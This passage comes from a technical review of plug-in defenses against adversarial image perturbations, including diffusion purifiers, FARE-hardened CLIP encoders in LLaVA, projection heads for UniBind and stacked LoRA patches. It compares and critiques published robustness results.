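|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 50.6% | 62.1% | 62.1% |
| WRN-70-16 | 52.1% | 58.4% | 63.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Not given | 54.2% | Not given |

The 63.9% presumably comes from tuning through WRN-70-16, although *AMRM-Pure* does not say so. If it does, the transferred purifier kept about half of the 12-point gain. Under L2 attacks it kept less, scoring 68.6%, compared with 66.6% before tuning and 75.5% for the best tuned version. There is no result for the untuned purifier on ResNet-50, so we can't tell how much of the gain carried over to that classifier. DiffPure also did worse with ResNet-50 (38.0%) than with WRN-70-16 (42.2%), so some of the drop may come from ResNet-50 itself.

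A front end trained only on a classifier's answers can fail completely. *Rapid Plug-in Defenders* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) built one from BERT, a pretrained language model, to compute a correction and add it to the image. They trained only its normalization weights, using the classifier's loss on a few attacked images drawn at random. For a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, training on ten images took 14 minutes and raised accuracy on attacked images from 0% to 44.3%.

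With a front end trained on CIFAR-100 for a vision transformer, the same WRN-28-10 reached only 7.4% accuracy, worse than guessing among ten classes. But the same front end gave a CIFAR-10 vision transformer 51.2%, more than the 36.3% it reached with a front end trained directly for it. The change of architecture, not dataset, therefore seems to have caused the failure. Both transformers were fine-tuned from models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, so they may have been similar enough to share a defense. All these figures are grey-box.

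### A new task on the same backbone

A pixel-trained denoiser needs no retraining for a new task, although the task may depend on detail that the denoiser removes. An internal update trained on one task's answers usually must be retrained for another. The exception is an update, or a fully fine-tuned encoder, that keeps the backbone's embeddings almost unchanged on clean images.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, developed the best-known method of this kind, FARE. Many vision-language models consist of CLIP's image encoder, a language model and a small connecting part that learned to read CLIP's embeddings. If a hardened encoder gives the same embeddings as the original, the other parts can stay as they are. FARE therefore minimizes

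L = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

where φ₀ is the original encoder, φ is the new one, x is a clean image and z is an attacked version. The loss needs no labels. It also limits how far clean embeddings can drift, because leaving the image alone (z = x) is one of the attacker's options.

TeCoA, an earlier method, trains CLIP adversarially to classify ImageNet. Schlarmann and colleagues give two reasons why this carries over less well. First, the training protects only the distinctions among ImageNet's classes, so it may distort others. Second, the training compares images with class names by cosine similarity, which depends on an embedding's direction but not its length. If training tripled the length of every embedding, CLIP's classifications would stay the same, but the connecting part of a vision-language model would receive numbers three times as large as those it was trained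 on.

They also prove that keeping embeddings close preserves CLIP's ability to match images with text. The cosine similarity between an image and any text changes by at most

2 · ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ / ‖φ₀(x)‖

For example, if the original embedding has length 10 and the new one is 0.5 away, the similarity changes by at most 0.1.

To test the method, Schlarmann and colleagues put hardened encoders into LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, without retraining its other parts. They ran the attacks through the whole model. The caption scores measure agreement with human captions and can exceed 100, while the other columns are accuracies in percent:

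| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 | 20.7 | 9.3 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 | 31.9 | 9.1 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 | 27.6 | 10.9 |

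One hardened encoder improved captioning and two kinds of question answering. The hardened encoders also worked in OpenFlamingo, which has a different language model. When both methods were trained against perturbations of up to 4/255, FARE lost much less clean performance than TeCoA and was about as robust or slightly more so. Training took two passes over ImageNet, or about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

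FARE changes all of the encoder's weights, so the backbone is no longer frozen. But a defender could use the same loss to train only a low-rank update, which would also serve every task on that encoder. A front end can serve all of those tasks too, since one version of the guided denoiser from 2017 used a very similar loss on a classifier's internal features.

### Adding a robust head after the encoder

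A defender can also leave the whole encoder unchanged and correct its output. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) does this for UniBind, which embeds images, video, sound, thermal images and other inputs in one shared space. UniBind classifies an input by finding the nearest class center, a fixed embedding that represents the class.

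One method adds a small network, called a projection head, for each type of input. It first trains the head to return clean embeddings unchanged, then trains it on attacked inputs. Some versions do this second step through rank-8 LoRA modules inside the head. Other tasks can still use the encoder's original output, and one pass through the encoder can serve both the robust and the ordinary version. This is an advantage over LoRA inside the encoder, which changes the features for every task that shares the pass.

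With heads trained on the ordinary classification loss, accuracy under attack at 8/255 rose from 0.2% to 98.6% on thermal images and from 1.5% to 48.3% on sound. Both final figures are higher than accuracy on clean inputs, which was 74.5% for thermal images and 40.1% for sound. An attack designed against the whole system cannot leave accuracy above the clean level, because the attacker could always leave the input unchanged. The attacks must therefore have targeted the encoder without the new head.

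The thermal dataset has only two classes, which may explain the 98.6% accuracy. An attack on the encoder pushes each image towards the other class, and a head trained on such images can learn to reverse the answer. Accuracy rose as the attack got stronger, from 93.0% at 2/255 to 98.6% at 8/255. An attacker who knew about the head would not push images in a direction it reverses.

On ordinary ImageNet photos, accuracy under attack at 8/255 rose only from 0.3% to 4.7%, and clean accuracy fell by 19 points. If an attack has already given a photo of a dog the embedding of a cat, the head may be able to do little to correct it. The LoRA versions often kept more clean accuracy but lost robustness. On sound, LoRA raised clean accuracy from 40.1% to 70.5% and lowered accuracy under attack from 48.3% to 2.3%.

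### A new attack or noise level

To use a new noise level in randomized smoothing, the defender has to retrain most adapters and the denoisers from 2020, but not a diffusion model trained on the full range of noise levels.

New attacks are harder to prepare for because the defender doesn't choose them. A front end tuned against one kind of perturbation sometimes protects against another. *AMRM-Pure* tuned its front end against L-infinity attacks, which also raised the tuning classifier's accuracy under L2 attacks from 64.5% to 73.6%.

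Neddo, Atindama and colleagues (2025), in *Elytra*, propose patching models the way software companies patch security flaws. When someone discovers a new attack, the defender trains a small LoRA module against it and adds it to the model. They tested this on ViT-B and Swin-B models that recognize traffic signs, using rank-16 patches for five attacks: a one-step gradient attack, PGD, AutoAttack, and square and circular stickers.

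A patch for one attack did not always help much against another. On images attacked with AutoAttack, ViT-B had 73.7% accuracy without a patch, 97.0% with the PGD patch and 75.4% with the square-sticker patch. A model exposed to both pixel attacks and stickers therefore needs a broader patch or several patches.

### Can patches be stacked?

Neddo and colleagues combined patches in two ways. They trained patches separately and merged them afterwards, or they trained each new patch with all the earlier ones already in place:

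| Patches on the model | ViT-B, clean | ViT-B, AutoAttack | Swin-B, clean | Swin-B, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 73.7% | 97.7% | 83.4% |
| AutoAttack only | 99.0% | 97.9% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Two merged (circle, AutoAttack) | 99.2% | 97.1% | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| Three merged (plus square) | 98.9% | 92.2% | 95.0% | 82.6% |
| Four merged (plus PGD) | 90.5% | 81.9% | 73.2% | 60.4% |
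| All five merged | 59.3% | 54.0% | 45.7% | 46.2% |
| All five trained in sequence | 99.4% | 98.4% | 99.6% | 99.1% |

Merging worked for this pair of patches but failed badly with all five. Separately trained patches may each learn much of the same correction. If one patch raises a score by the right amount, adding five together raises it by five times that amount. Neddo and colleagues describe the merging as an average, which should prevent this. Averaging small updates would also be more likely to bring the model back towards its unpatched performance on clean images than to push it far below. The code may instead have added the patches at full strength, or averaged A and B separately, which does not give the average of the products BA.

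Training in sequence avoids the problem because each patch learns to correct only the errors that earlier patches left. Reversing the order made almost no difference. The separate error rates imply that the patched ViT-B classified at least 93.8% of the test images correctly under all five attacks. However, these patches can't be removed as freely as separately trained ones. A defender can remove the newest patch and return to a tested model, but removing an earlier one leaves later patches on a model they were not trained for.

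A denoiser and a classifier can conflict in the same way if the defender trains them separately, as happened with the diffusion denoiser in front of a noise-trained BEiT-large.

The evidence that stacking preserves robustness is still weak, because Neddo and colleagues computed the attacks against the unpatched model. The attacks also seem mild, since the unpatched ViT-B classified 73.7% of the AutoAttack images correctly. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, ViT-B had 0% robust accuracy without adversarial training. To find out whether a stack is robust, researchers would have to compute new attacks after adding each patch, against the model with all its patches.

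### A new kind of image

How well a purifier works depends on which images its diffusion model has learned to generate. Wu, Li and colleagues tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. With a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 87.5% on clean images and 71.9% on attacked ones. With one trained on ImageNet, the figures were 91.4% and 0.6%. They conclude that a new field needs its own diffusion model, which takes a lot of time and data to train.

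The higher clean accuracy suggests that the noise may instead have been too weak to hide the attack. A purifier that modeled the images poorly should damage clean ones too, but this one seems to have changed them very little. The ImageNet diffusion models commonly used for purification take 256 × 256 images, so a CIFAR-10 image has to be enlarged eightfold in each direction. As with the enlarged images in the certification experiments, this makes the noise effectively much weaker. Raising the noise level on the enlarged images would test this explanation.

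Other results show that a purifier can work on images whose content differs from its training data. On web pages, Lin and colleagues used purifiers built on an ImageNet diffusion model. The best kept most of the agent's accuracy, although purification did more harm to photographs of text. A defender who reuses a purifier this way has to check image size, noise level and accuracy again.

Defenses trained through a model also have a mixed record. FARE was trained only on ImageNet photos but protected LLaVA on other image collections. The version trained at 4/255 reduced LLaVA's accuracy on clean images by about a quarter for questions about text in the images, but by only 8% for general questions. The difference may be due to ImageNet containing few images that require reading.

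The BERT-based front end of Wu, Li and colleagues transferred well from CIFAR-10 to handwritten digits, with 90.4% accuracy under attack compared with 92.8% for one trained on digits. Moving from CIFAR-10 to the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy under attack from 34.8% to 12.9%, even though the two datasets' images are the same size and fairly similar.

### Models behind an API

A customer whose only access to a model is sending images and receiving answers through an API can add a front end but not an adapter, because an adapter needs access to the model's internal features. The provider could add an adapter and switch it on for certain customers.

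The customer has to use a surrogate model or estimate gradients from many queries to train a front end on a classifier's outputs. When Salman and colleagues protected the four commercial services, denoisers fine-tuned on public ResNets generally gave better certificates than those trained only to match pixels, although none of the services had disclosed its model.

With smoothing, the customer pays for a query for every noisy copy. Salman and colleagues used 100 copies of each of 100 images, or 10,000 queries for one denoiser on one service. With 100 copies, σ = 0.25 and the usual 0.1% error rate, they could certify a radius of at most about 0.37, even if every copy received the same label. On Microsoft's service, 1,000 copies gave better certificates but required ten times as many queries.

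The provider may replace the model without the customer knowing. The denoiser may keep working, but the old certificates no longer apply because they were computed from the previous version's predictions. To get valid certificates, the customer has to resend the noisy copies to the new model.
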